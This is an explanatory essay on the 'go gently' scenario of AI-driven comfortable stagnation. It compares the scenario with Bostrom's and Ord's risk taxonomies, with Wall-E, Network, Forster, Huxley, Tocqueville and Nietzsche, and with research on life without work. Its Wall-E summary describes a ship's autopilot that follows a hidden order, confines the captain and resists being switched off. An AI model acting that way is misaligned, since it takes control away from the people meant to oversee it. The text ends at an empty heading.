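# Comfortable stagnation: AI futures in which people are provided for and entertained but stop advancing

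## What is the "go gently" scenario?

The go-gently scenario is a possible future in which artificial intelligence keeps people comfortable and entertained while humanity gives up large long-term undertakings. AI does not turn on its makers, and no war ends civilisation. People still have food, medicine and entertainment, and most have no job and need none. Long-run human ambition lapses, meaning that few people pursue goals beyond their own comfort and lifetime, such as understanding physics or settling space, though almost nobody forbids it.

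Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, gave this future its name and its most detailed telling, a fictional timeline that runs from the summer of 2025 to 2035. They published it on 1 June 2025 in answer to a call for alternative timelines that came with AI 2027, a scenario whose writers tried to describe as concretely as they could a decade of superhuman AI with effects larger than those of the Industrial Revolution. (That scenario has since brought its writers, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, worldwide fame, according to the blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.)

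The word "medium" in the title refers to how much AI changes the world. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues call a future "low" if new AI has little effect, and "high" if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, brings about utopia, dystopia or extinction. A medium future has very large effects without superintelligence. They thought it nearly certain that a medium or high future would arrive within five to ten years. They were less confident about the particular ending they wrote, and expected to be wrong on details and very probably on larger matters. They mainly wanted to make one plausible future concrete enough for people to prepare against it.

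### The story, 2025 to 2035

The prologue is set in December 1972, as the last two people to walk on the Moon leave it. Humanity had reached the Moon in little more than a decade, using slide rules and computers with kilobytes of memory, and then stopped going. The rest of the story follows the same pattern on a larger scale.

Entertainment changes first. In the winter of 2025–26 a jokingly named company, ShutAI, launches OpenConnection, a social network on which AI makes most of the content. OpenConnection can in principle make whichever clip would hold a given user longest, whereas an ordinary network can only choose from existing clips. Every hour of viewing also supplies data for making the next clip better. Early results are patchy, but by May 2026 nearly one teenager in six uses it or a copycat, and these teenagers spend around 15% more time on social media than others their age. In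 the spring of 2027 ShutAI adds lifelike avatars with lasting personalities and memories, which serve as friends and soon as romantic partners. That summer teenagers spend 55% more time on social media than they did before OpenConnection, and 46% of people aged 25 to 30 report having no close human friends. By the autumn the system can also make long programmes, including new seasons of series that ended years ago.

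Jobs disappear more slowly. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, become about as reliable as people in the summer of 2026, and by autumn hiring for new knowledge work has fallen by more than two-thirds. In the spring of 2027 ShutAI sells a "drop-in worker" that can fill most office jobs. Roughly 4% of people are still clearly cleverer than the best models, and the gap hardly closes afterwards because further gains in intelligence take so much computing power. But few jobs require that much intelligence. People who lose office work, or never find any, crowd into the trades. Robots then enter the trades too, and by December 2028 humanoid robots can do almost any physical task a person can. Reported unemployment rises from 6% in the winter of 2026–27 to 10% in January 2028, 15% in February 2029 and 25% by the end of that year, while the economy grows by 20% a year.

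Politicians in the scenario do as little as they can for as long as they can. President Trump sends every adult a cheque for $2,000 in the winter of 2027–28, rejects a proposal to share out 20% of the profits of AI and robotics companies, and sends three more cheques before the November election. His vice-president, Vance, supports a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work required, and wins the election. OpenConnection helps him with cheap and very effective personalised advertisements. His opponent tries to buy the same ones, but they inexplicably have no effect. A court orders equal access, ShutAI ignores the order, and most people are too worried about jobs to care. In February 2029 Vance signs a UBI of $1,000 a month for each adult, with more for families with children. The government pays for it by raising taxes on companies and capital gains and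 by printing money.

Twelve thousand dollars a year would not have bought an American much comfort in 2025, so the comfort in the ending has to come mostly from falling costs, as robots make and deliver nearly everything. The result is usually called post-scarcity, a condition in which automated production meets everyone's basic needs at very little cost. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues don't use the word, but they describe something close to it. In their scenario, keeping ordinary people in decent comfort has become cheap, and enough powerful people object morally to letting most of humanity die.

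The timeline then skips five years to 2035. A third of Americans still have a job in name, and perhaps a fifth of those do anything that is arguably real work. Most people spend their days on OpenConnection. About a third of parents put serious effort into bringing up their children, and the rest leave it to a rented robot. Few people become parents. The total fertility rate (TFR), the average number of children per woman over her lifetime, is approaching 0.1, while a population needs about 2.1 to hold steady. None of the feared disasters has happened. Terrorists have tried engineered diseases and killed a handful of people, and the worst cyberattack blacked out an area the size of Nevada for two days. A small group of company owners and politicians has a stable hold on a great deal of power.

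### The chain of causes

Without the jokes and the election, the story comes down to six steps.

1. Income without work. Machines take over nearly all jobs, and a UBI together with cheap goods keeps people comfortable without wages.
2. Absorbing entertainment. AI-made media and companions fill the hours that work used to fill, along with most of the hours that friends and hobbies used to fill.
3. Loss of skill and striving. People who need nothing and are never bored stop learning difficult things and stop attempting them.
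4. A stable ruling order. The few who own the machines keep everyone else fed and content, and no revolt, coup or rival upsets the arrangement.
5. Few births. Artificial partners and endless amusement draw people away from starting families.
6. No expansion. Nobody settles space or finishes the large scientific projects, and in time nobody could.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues support these steps very unevenly. They describe jobs, entertainment and the political settlement season by season, with figures. The loss of striving and the collapse in births mostly happen in the five years they leave out, so a reader sees the before and after but not the change itself. That matters most at the third step. If some four per cent of people can still outthink the machines, America alone has around ten million such adults, and in 2027 the story has them firmly ahead of AI in frontier research. By 2035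 a very clever human occasionally directs a few laboratories. The story partly explains what became of people who watched videos all day because no one would hire them, but it explains much less about what became of those whose work was still worth more than a machine's.

Some of the steps could also happen without the others. People in the story begin to give OpenConnection most of their free time while most adults still have jobs, so the second step could happen without the first. Humanity could also stop expanding without its population shrinking, since even a steady population of ten billion contented people would be stagnant if they attempted nothing. A low birth rate does make the ending bleaker and harder to reverse.

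### What "go" means

The scenario takes its name from a sentence in its final scene. After a list of what humanity never does (reach the stars, master physics, explain consciousness) comes "Instead, we go gently," followed by a line from the film *Network* about necessities provided, anxieties tranquilised and boredom amused. "Go gently" presumably echoes Dylan Thomas's poem urging a dying man not to go gentle into the night, so it easily suggests death.

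One commenter under the post did read it that way, and objected that extinction wouldn't follow. If the economy ran itself, everyone had an income and robots minded the children, any group that wanted large families, for religious reasons or for status, would grow exponentially. Extinction would need something more, such as laws or machines that steered people away from having children. A second commenter took "go" to mean going into obscurity. On this reading, people live on aimlessly for many thousands of years, until an asteroid or some other cosmic accident kills them because they never built the defences or colonies that would have saved them. This commenter expected people to have more children in such a world, since a lack of time and money keeps many people from having them now.

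One author replied that the second reading was closer. The line was about "the end of human endeavor", not outright extinction, though the author did expect births to fall steeply. The author thought an artificial boyfriend or girlfriend more attractive and supportive than any human would divert many of the impulses that lead people to start families. Far fewer people would have children out of religious or moral conviction, though some still would. The author put the chance of a massive population crash, far worse than current forecasts, at roughly 70%.

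That figure is a guess at how likely a crash would be if everything else in the story happened more or less as written, and the author added that it depended heavily on how addictive AI social media turned out to be. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues do not estimate how likely the scenario itself is.

The reply also fits the story less well than it first appears. At a TFR of 0.1, a thousand people (half of them women) would have about fifty children, and those fifty would have two or three. After a century at that rate, too few people would remain to make up a stagnant society. Either the birth rate in the story recovers at some point, perhaps because of the large families the first commenter had in mind, or "go" does mean a slow extinction. The author's gloss is a better guide to the scenario's purpose. The end of large undertakings defines the scenario, and a population crash would probably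 accompany it.

### Human stagnation and technological stagnation

The scenario's account of 2035 fits oddly with the idea of stagnation. Robots build automated laboratories and work in them, testing countless drugs, and medicine advances three times as fast as it did in the mid-2020s and is still speeding up. Cures for most cancers look likely within a decade, and treatments that slow ageing seem about as near. If the economy has also kept up its 20% annual growth since 2029 (this isn't stated), it is three times as large as it was then.

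Human stagnation is a state in which people stop adding to knowledge, institutions or reach, whether or not machines continue to. Technological stagnation is a state in which technology stops advancing, whether people or machines were advancing it. In the story, America in 2035 is deep in human stagnation, but its technology has stalled only in some areas and is advancing rapidly in others.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues explain the split. In their world, an AI with encyclopaedic knowledge and many robot hands is good enough for testing drugs, but fundamental physics or nanotechnology would take either superintelligence, which nobody can build, or an enormous effort by human geniuses, which nobody makes. This explanation is coherent for physics but works much less well for space travel. Settling the solar system looks mostly like engineering, which cheap and tireless robots ought to be good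 at, and the scenario's prologue is a reminder that people reached the Moon with slide rules. The machines could surely build rockets, so if no one goes, it must be because no one with any say over the machines wants to. A lack of desire among ordinary viewers of OpenConnection isn't enough to guarantee that. Another reader of the scenario went further, suggesting that if AI can run the laboratories, progress might continue even after human extinction.

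Whether such progress would matter depends partly on who counts as "humanity". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses this in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book of the same name. He cares about the future of humanity "or our rightful heirs", who need not be *Homo sapiens*. They might include artificial minds if those minds could fulfil the potential people have now. By that standard, an AI civilisation that explored the galaxy for its own purposes might be a success. The AIs in the go-gently story aren't obviously such heirs, because they test drugs, mind children and make videos, and nothing in the story suggests that they pursue anything of their own.

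### Where it falls among recognised catastrophes

Philosophers were classifying the ways humanity's future could fail long before this story appeared. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, and he proposed a broader classification. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. He measured that potential against "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. A technologically mature civilisation could presumably colonise space with self-replicating probes and remake human biology.

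The first of four classes is human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way so bad and so impossible to fix that only a small part of the achievable value ever comes about. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in a good way, but later developments permanently wreck the outcome.

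The go-gently ending looks like permanent stagnation, specifically the kind Bostrom called plateauing, in which progress levels off perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity. He thought rapid modern change made plateauing look less imminent than it otherwise might, and his example was a stable world regime that blocks new technology. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues in effect describe a second way that progress could plateau, without anyone blocking it.

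The fit is loose, though, partly because of the acceleration in medicine. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and explicitly not the biological species. If AI counts as such life and keeps improving technology until it reaches maturity, then the future is not stagnation by his definitions, however idle the people are. It would instead fall under flawed realisation, which has a subclass, unconsummated realisation, for civilisations that develop mature technology but fail to put it to good use. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without some other crucial ingredient. People living comfortably among machines that could do almost anything would be a similar but more modest case.

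Bostrom noted that one could in principle establish whether extinction or stagnation had happened without deciding what is good, but identifying a flawed realisation takes a value judgement. So if technology really does stop, the go-gently world is an existential catastrophe by definition, whatever its inhabitants think of it. Bostrom added that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition, be bad all things considered. If technology continues without people, whether that world is an existential catastrophe depends on an argument about value.

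All four classes also concern lasting losses, but the story ends ten years after it begins. Bostrom argued that the longer the period, the less likely a civilisation is to stay between bare survival and maturity, and that it eventually rises above that range or falls below it. Nothing in the timeline explains why the America of 2035 would still be like that in 2135, and with so few births it's hard to see how it could be.

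In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) described existential catastrophes as kinds of lock-in, states of society that have become permanent or nearly impossible to reverse. These may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". In a 2019 talk in London, Ord illustrated the non-extinction cases with a world in ruins and a world in chains, the second under a totalitarian regime that can sustain itself for ever. The go-gently world is neither, but Ord's scheme can still include it because he classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

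The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Dystopia* distinguishes undesired dystopias, which nobody wants, from enforced ones, which some people want, and desired ones, which most people want. An undesired dystopia can arise when people exhaust a shared resource, because each does what is best for himself and all of them end up worse off. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar example of the enforced kind. For the desired kind, the entry uses Bostrom's example of a brilliant and busy civilisation whose members have no conscious experience and therefore no welfare, whatever they may say about their lives.

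Go-gently is most naturally a desired dystopia, since nobody makes people open OpenConnection. But they fairly clearly want just the next few hours of it, and no one in the story is asked whether science should end or whether there should be a next generation. Some of what happens looks more like the exhausted resource. A young person whose friends have all gone over to avatars has less reason to put the phone down, and each one who stays on makes the outside world a little emptier for the rest. There is also some enforcement, in the rigged advertising, the ignored court order and what Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues call propaganda on OpenConnection. Even before counting that propaganda, they put the concentration of power in 2035 on a par with the worst eras of history.

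The story may also make the transition too easy, since four cheques and a basic income are enough to deal with mass unemployment. When the interviewer Andy Fitch asked Ord what might raise overall existential risk without itself being a catastrophe, one of Ord's examples was mass unemployment caused by AI. He expected severe international tension and governments that didn't know what their citizens should do, and he thought new ideologies might grow up in response, as communism and totalitarianism had in the twentieth century.

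The last difficulty is that calling this scenario a "dystopia" implies that it has little or no value, which is a strong claim. Bostrom's civilisation without consciousness would be worthless on a wide range of moral theories, because it contains nobody whose life could go well. The people of 2035, however, are conscious, well fed and mostly not unhappy, and they may soon be free of cancer. A classical utilitarian, who counts up happiness, might still accept something close to the claim, because even a world where everyone for ever enjoyed the life of today's most privileged people would contain only a tiny fraction of the happiness that the future could have held. The EA Forum gives that case as a possible dystopia on utilitarian grounds. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might see very little wrong with the comfortable, dwindling population of 2035.

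## How does it compare with Wall-E, Network and older stories of comfortable decline?

The line from *Network* that closes the go-gently story comes from a sales pitch. *Network* (1976), written by Paddy Chayefsky and directed by Sidney Lumet, is a satire of American television. Its main character, Howard Beale, is a news anchor who breaks down on air and becomes hugely popular by shouting about his anger. When Beale learns that a Saudi conglomerate is about to buy CCA, the company that owns his network, he urges his viewers to protest, and they stop the deal by sending six million telegrams to the White House. CCA's chairman, Arthur Jensen, then calls Beale in for a talk.

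### What Jensen is selling

In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of *Network* (1976), Jensen begins by saying that he used to sell sewing machines and hairbrushes, and that people say he can sell anything. He tells Beale that nations and peoples no longer exist, only the flow of money, and that the real nations are companies such as IBM, AT&T and Exxon. He says Beale has interfered with the natural order and must atone. Then he describes a perfect world, without war, famine or oppression, that today's children will live to see. It will be a single holding company for which "all men will work to serve a common profit", as WNYC (2011) quotes the screenplay, and in which all will hold a share of stock. The three phrases about necessities, anxieties and boredom come after this.

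Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues keep the three phrases from Jensen's speech but leave out the two clauses before them, in which everyone works for a common profit and holds a share of stock. In their America of 2035, hardly anyone does real work, and ordinary people live on a UBI instead of a share of the profits. A shareholder has a legal claim on a company and can usually vote or sell the share, while someone living on a UBI has only the claim that the legislature keeps granting. Jensen's future is fairer in theory, although he never mentions who would run the holding company.

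Nations also still exist in the scenario. The American government has the only nuclear weapons and stealth fighters that matter, and fear of its response is one reason no technology executive attempts a coup. ShutAI's behaviour in court does fit Jensen's view of the world, though.

Chayefsky never shows the world that Jensen describes. He shows Beale preaching it, and the sermon fails. Beale tells his viewers that the individual is finished and that they are as replaceable as piston rods. They find this depressing, and by early July the show has lost eleven points in the ratings. Jensen insists on keeping him on air whatever it costs. The network's executives, who expect to lose over $40 million a year, arrange for terrorists to shoot Beale during the broadcast, as the opening of another show's season. Even the chairman of the parent company can't make people watch something they don't enjoy,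 which is a small point against the idea that whoever owns the screens can put whatever they like on them. (OpenConnection, which makes a different clip for every viewer, would have an easier job than Beale had.)

Beale's rise also fits awkwardly with the idea of tranquillised anxieties, because rage made him popular. Jacobs (2026) interviewed the film scholar Jason Ludwig for *The profound prescience of a 1970s masterpiece*, which marked the film's fiftieth anniversary. Ludwig described today's media as loud and conspiratorial, with "everyone is Howard Beale" as his summary, and said people must be ever more outrageous to get noticed. If he is right, a system built to hold attention might keep people furious instead of calm. Furious people may still do nothing except watch, but their society would be less restful than the one in the scenario.

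### The passengers in Wall-E

One reader of the scenario compared its people to those in *Wall-E*, Andrew Stanton's 2008 animated film for Pixar. In the film, a corporation called Buy n Large, whose chief executive is also President of Earth, has buried the planet in rubbish. Early in the twenty-second century, it evacuates everyone on starliners and promises to clean up the planet within five years. The clean-up fails, and in 2110 the chief executive secretly orders the ships' autopilots never to return, because the Earth has become too toxic.

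Nearly seven hundred years later, the passengers of one ship, the Axiom, are still on what was meant to be a cruise. They lie in hovering chairs, robots bring them everything, and they talk through screens even to people lying next to them. The captain has little to do because the autopilot, AUTO, flies the ship. A robot probe returns with a living seedling, a sign that the Earth is recovering. If the captain puts the plant in a detector, the ship will take everyone home. AUTO, still following the order of 2110, tries to get rid of the plant. The captain watches recordings of the Earth and decides that people must go back and save it. AUTO confines him to his quarters, but he tricks it, gets out of his chair and switches it off by hand. The ship lands, the passengers take their first steps on the ground, and the closing credits show them and the robots restoring the planet.

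Habit and a hidden order keep the passengers in *Wall-E* aboard their ship, and once the captain overrules the order, the habits give way almost at once. The go-gently scenario has no such order, so its people would each have to stop using OpenConnection and find something else worth doing, without a sign like the film's seedling that the time had come. The passengers in *Wall-E* also start from a better position, because after seven centuries they still have a full ship, with children on it, and a captain with the authority to overrule the machine.

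In explaining the passengers, Stanton told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he had asked himself what would happen if people had all the food and health care they needed and "nothing but a perpetual vacation" to fill their time. He concluded that they would become big babies, since they had no reason to grow up. He denied that he was commenting on obesity. He told Christianity Today that the passengers were victims of the system they lived in, so distracted that they had lost touch with the people beside them. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'* (2008), an interview supplied by Disney, he said he liked the image of an infant becoming a toddler because it let him show humanity starting over.

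Stanton's starting question is almost exactly the go-gently premise, but he was worried about relationships. He thinks they are the point of living, and his passengers have lost theirs. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also worry about lost friendships, but their final list of regrets is about the stars, physics and consciousness. A ship full of sociable, affectionate passengers who never went anywhere would presumably have satisfied Stanton, even though humanity would still have stagnated.

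Stanton told CinemaBlend, in *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, that the idea for the passengers' shape came from an adviser to NASA, who had explained that astronauts on long voyages would lose bone unless engineers simulated gravity just right. In an early version of the film the humans were blobs of jelly. The best-known picture of what comfort does to people therefore began partly as a picture of the effects of bad artificial gravity. In Stanton's retelling the loss was also permanent ("You won't get it back"), but the film's ending doesn't reflect this. Rochfort (2014), writing for a student science blog, thought the passengers would probably have been unable to walk unaided even on the ship, let alone on Earth.

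Some critics disliked the way Stanton drew the Axiom's passengers. Dan Engber, in Slate's *Fat-E*, objected that the film goes out of its way to equate obesity with environmental collapse. He also doubted that sloth and overeating explain much about body weight, citing research in which DNA accounts for 80% of the variation. A reply in Grist, *The new film Wall-E gets it right*, correctly pointed out that the figure applies to individuals who live in the same environment. This weakens Engber's argument from genetics, because genes could explain most of the differences among the passengers without explaining why all of them are heavier than their ancestors. But his complaint about the imagery still holds. Whatever Stanton intended, he used fat bodies as the visible sign of a life without purpose, and they are a poor sign of it. The people of 2035 in the go-gently story have rapidly improving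 medicine and could easily be slimmer and fitter than people are now, but they would be just as stagnant.

### Four older versions

Long before *Wall-E*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville imagined adults kept in permanent childhood. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a form of oppression that democracies might fall into, and he thought the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it. He pictured a crowd of equal and similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures, family and friends. Above them is a vast, mild, protective government that looks after their security, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns. It resembles a parent, except that it tries to keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It rarely forces anyone to act, but it surrounds people with small rules until they stop acting for themselves.

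Tocqueville thought that such a government could coexist with elections. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then return to it, much as they do in the scenario's 2028 election. But his citizens are hard-working, and he didn't expect the arrangement to last. He argued that people who had given up managing their own affairs would choose their rulers badly, and that sooner or later they would either create freer institutions or submit to a single ruler.

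Friedrich Nietzsche described a similar condition with nobody in charge. In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), Zarathustra warns a crowd about "the last man", who believes he has invented happiness. Last men still work, because work is a pastime, but they take care that it doesn't tire them. Nobody wants to be rich or poor, to rule or to obey, because all of these are too much trouble. Anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. They ask what longing is, and what a star is, and blink. Zarathustra says that humanity still has soil rich enough to grow something higher, but that the soil will one day be exhausted. The crowd interrupts to ask him to make them into last men, whereas Beale's viewers changed the channel when they heard a comparable prophecy. Nietzsche despised the last man's contentment, but that doesn't settle whether it would be enough for a good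 future.

Of the older works, E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) comes closest to the scenario's daily life. Most of humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room where buttons summon food, music, a bath or a bed. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people, speaks to them through a glowing plate, and finds physical contact repulsive. She lectures on music and is always looking for new ideas, though her society distrusts ideas from direct experience. Her son Kuno wants to see her in person. He has trained his weak body and climbed to the surface through an old shaft, but the Machine's repair apparatus dragged him back.

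In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine keeps improving while its users decline. Forster separates human from technological stagnation when he writes that "progress had come to mean the progress of the Machine". Each worker knows his own small duty to the Machine better and better, but nobody understands the whole. When faults appear, first in the music and then in the beds and the air, people complain for a while and get used to them. Then the repair apparatus fails, the Machine stops, and everyone inside dies. Before he dies, Kuno tells his mother that he has met people living on the surface, who will carry on.

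Stuart Russell calls this loss of competence enfeeblement. The go-gently story contains no such breakdown, but the commenter who compared it to *Wall-E* suggested how one could happen. The commenter doubted that entertainment could absorb nearly everyone, and thought the population might grow enormously because AI had become so good at distributing goods. People would then depend on logistics so complicated that a small fault could starve millions.

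Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) differs from the scenario more than its reputation suggests. Ten World Controllers govern a planet of two billion people. Hatchery workers grow babies in bottles and sort them into castes, and recordings played during sleep teach children to like their caste's way of life. Adults have casual sex, films they can feel as well as see, and soma, a drug that removes unhappiness without a hangover. People had accepted control after a terrible war, in return for peace and stability. By the time of the novel, hardly anyone can want a different life, because the state has designed their desires.

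The Controllers in the novel also deliberately keep everyone in work. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for western Europe, explains that technology could cut the working day to three or four hours. When the state tried this across Ireland, it caused unrest and a large rise in soma use, so the state leaves thousands of labour-saving inventions unused. It also restricts science, since any discovery might upset the social order. Mond, once a gifted physicist, had to choose between exile to an island, where he could have continued his research, and a career as a Controller. Near the end, he sends two dissatisfied men to islands. A third rebel, who grew up outside the system, hangs himself, and the World State carries on as before.

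### Side by side

| Account | Who provides | Who rules | Did people choose it? | Does knowledge still grow? | Can people undo it? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-gently scenario | AI, robots and a UBI | Company owners and politicians | Mostly, a few hours at a time | Medicine does, mainly through machines; fundamental physics stalls | Perhaps, but nobody tries | In comfort, with very few births |
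| *Network* (Jensen's speech) | One worldwide company, with everyone working | The company | Jensen is still selling it | He doesn't mention it | He thinks it inevitable | It never arrives in the film |
| *Wall-E* | Buy n Large's robots | The captain in name, the autopilot in practice | The first passengers expected a short trip | No | Yes | The passengers go home and rebuild |
| "The Machine Stops" | The Machine | A committee in name, the Machine in practice | Yes, over generations | The Machine improves for a time; people recycle old ideas | Not from inside | The Machine fails and its users die |
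| *Brave New World* | The state, with everyone working | Ten Controllers | Once, after a war; the state now designs people to like it | The Controllers restrict it | Rebels can only leave | It continues unchanged |
| Tocqueville's mild despotism | The state, with citizens working | An elected government | Yes, and they keep voting for it | Little, as minds grow dull | Yes, through free institutions | In freer institutions or a single master |
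| Nietzsche's last man | The last men, working lightly | Nobody | Yes, eagerly | They know the past but create nothing | Not once the soil is exhausted | Not soon; last men live longest |

People work in four of the six older accounts, so their rulers have some need of them. Huxley's Controllers need lift operators, and Tocqueville's government needs taxpayers. These people could in principle strike, but the idle majority of 2035 has no work to withhold and depends on the goodwill of the machines' owners, who need nothing from it. The passengers in *Wall-E* are in a similar position, except that the machinery looking after them no longer has an owner who might decide to stop providing for them.

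The go-gently scenario differs from nearly all the others in the column on knowledge. In most of the others, knowledge stands still because rulers hold it back or because nobody cares, and the robots on the Axiom seem to have invented nothing important in seven hundred years. Forster's story is the only one in which machines improve as people decline, and even his Machine eventually breaks down because nobody understands it. None of the six is much of a guide to a world in which AI cures cancer while people watch videos.

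Huxley's Controllers and AUTO also want things to stay as they are, so a reader can imagine arguing with Mond or switching AUTO off. Nietzsche's last men have no such master, and in this respect they are the closest match to the go-gently scenario. The scenario's owners and politicians profit from the arrangement, but as far as the story goes, none of them set out to end human ambition.

### What the stories are worth as evidence

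A good story can show how the parts of a mechanism might fit together and make a slow process easier to notice. Forster's characters get used to each new fault, which illustrates decline more memorably than a definition would. But the writer decides what happens, so the outcome isn't evidence that the mechanism would work that way outside the story.

*Wall-E* is an unusually good example of this. After an early screening, Stanton thought half the audience believed the passengers would fail to cope on Earth and die out, so Pixar made the hopeful reading clear by adding animated credits in which they thrive. It was the filmmakers who decided that humanity in the film could recover from seven centuries of idleness.

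The seven accounts of comfortable decline are not independent observations, because later writers grew up with earlier ones' books and films. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, for example, quote *Network*. The accounts do show that the fear is old. Tocqueville had it in 1840, and electric light, a good deal of physics and two world wars came afterward. That could mean that the fear is mistaken, or that nobody until now had machines that could provide for people.

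In hindsight, fiction also seems better at prediction than it was, because people rarely revisit the satires that guessed wrong. *Network* probably does deserve its reputation for foresight. Ross Melnick, the other scholar in Jacobs's article, found that it hardly shocks his students, because they already know the world it shows.

A contented society in which nothing happens makes a dull plot, so writers bring in a rebel, a seedling or a mechanical failure. Stories of comfortable decline may therefore contain more collapses and rescues than real comfortable decline would, and how often these occur in fiction is not evidence of how stable such a society would be. Huxley's Irish experiment is the closest any of these works comes to a test of whether people need work. He made up the result, but a real trial that gave a whole population more free time and measured what they did with it would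 be good evidence.

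## Would people stop striving if they no longer had to work?

Nobody has run Huxley's Irish experiment in real life, freeing a whole population from work and watching what it did. But many individuals already live without a job, or keep a job they don't need, and researchers have followed some of them for decades. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Google DeepMind, reviews what this research might mean for a future in which AI makes paid work scarce or optional. It compares lottery winners, unemployed people, retirees, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses who depend on a partner's income.

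The evidence on wellbeing is only partly relevant to whether people would stop striving, because a person can be content while attempting nothing, and many ambitious people are miserable. But it helps show how stable the go-gently scenario would be, since a society could hardly settle permanently into life without work if most people found it unbearable.

### People who already live without a job

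Most people who win enough money to stop working continue to work. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners did so. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American studies, where winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if they were younger, had rewarding jobs, or saw work as a large part of who they were. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours.

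This is probably the most encouraging finding in the review, but the winners kept jobs they already had. In this scenario, employers have given the jobs to machines, so wanting to keep working wouldn't be enough.

Unemployed people, who want a job and can't find one, do much worse. Researchers study factory closures because everyone loses their job, including people who were healthy and doing well. From such cases, Chan and colleagues conclude that losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income explains, and that the harm grows the longer someone stays out of work. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, losing a job in a plant closure raised the risk of death by 79% in the year of the loss and by 11% twenty years later.

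Some research finds, though, that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs. Many people don't enjoy their work, and the unemployed spend those hours on leisure. They are unhappy mainly when they judge their lives as a whole. The people of 2035 in the scenario could easily be like this, enjoying their afternoons but feeling, when they thought about it, that they had wasted the decade.

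Retirees also have no job, but over 90% of American retirees in several large surveys were satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. No group declined permanently, but the sample included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so the results may be too positive. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that illness, a layoff or caring duties forced them to retire, and their wellbeing falls much as it does among the unemployed.

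Even a happy retirement may have drawbacks. On average, retirees report a slightly weaker sense of purpose than workers, though people who leave exhausting jobs with little autonomy often report a stronger one. Economists who compared countries with different retirement rules found that retiring early lowers cognitive ability.

In the Gulf states, citizens mostly had jobs, but the state provided them on unusually generous terms. In 2001 most of these countries employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, with better security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Before oil prices crashed in 2014, many young citizens stayed unemployed by choice while they waited for one of these posts. They may be a better test of whether people stop striving than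 the contented officials, because they turned down harder jobs to wait for easier ones. But their choice isn't good evidence of a loss of drive, because ambitious people would also be expected to prefer higher pay and shorter hours.

The last group is dependent spouses. In one study of mothers, wellbeing depended mostly on whether a woman's situation matched what she wanted. Mothers at home who wanted a job fared worst, even worse than mothers who worked out of financial need but would have preferred to be at home. Women with their own income also find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. People who depended on a state or a company for everything might likewise find it hard to leave.

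### What work gives besides pay

Marie Jahoda, an Austrian-born social psychologist, proposed the best-known explanation of why unemployment hurts so much. People take a job for the pay, which she called its manifest benefit. But a job also has five unintended benefits, which she called latent. It divides up the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them a status and an identity, keeps them regularly active, and ties them to a purpose larger than their own. She thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these latent benefits.

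David Fryer, another psychologist, argued instead that the damage comes mainly from losing the pay, because a person without money can't plan or act on plans. A survey of unemployed Australians partly supported both views. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing, but status, structured time and collective purpose also mattered. Social contact and regular activity made no significant difference.

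A sufficiently generous UBI would cure most of the harm of unemployment if Fryer were entirely right, but not if Jahoda is even partly right. Chan and colleagues agree with Jahoda on this, calling purely material measures valuable but far from sufficient. Of Jahoda's five benefits, collective purpose is the closest to long-run human ambition, and a UBI does not provide it.

Chan and colleagues explain the differences between their groups by three factors.

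1. Choice. People who leave work voluntarily do well, and people who lose it against their will do badly. Beyond that first decision, people also need enough independence to change their situation later.
2. Other sources of the latent benefits. Volunteering, hobbies and state-provided jobs can supply some of what a job does. Older people seem to gain from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week.
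3. Social setting. Unemployment hurts more where people see working as a duty, and less where welfare is generous.

Two studies offer evidence for the third factor. When unemployed Germans reached the age at which they could call themselves retired, their life satisfaction rose markedly, although their income and daily lives stayed almost the same. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% as people passed their country's early retirement age, again with no significant rise in government payments or social activity. These people seem to have felt better simply because retirement is more respectable than unemployment.

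Judged by these three factors, the worst years in the go-gently story would be around 2029, when a quarter of people who want work can't find it. They didn't choose to be unemployed, and most of their neighbours still have jobs. Life in 2035 might feel better, because hardly anyone does real work by then and there would be little shame in not working.

### What free money does to effort

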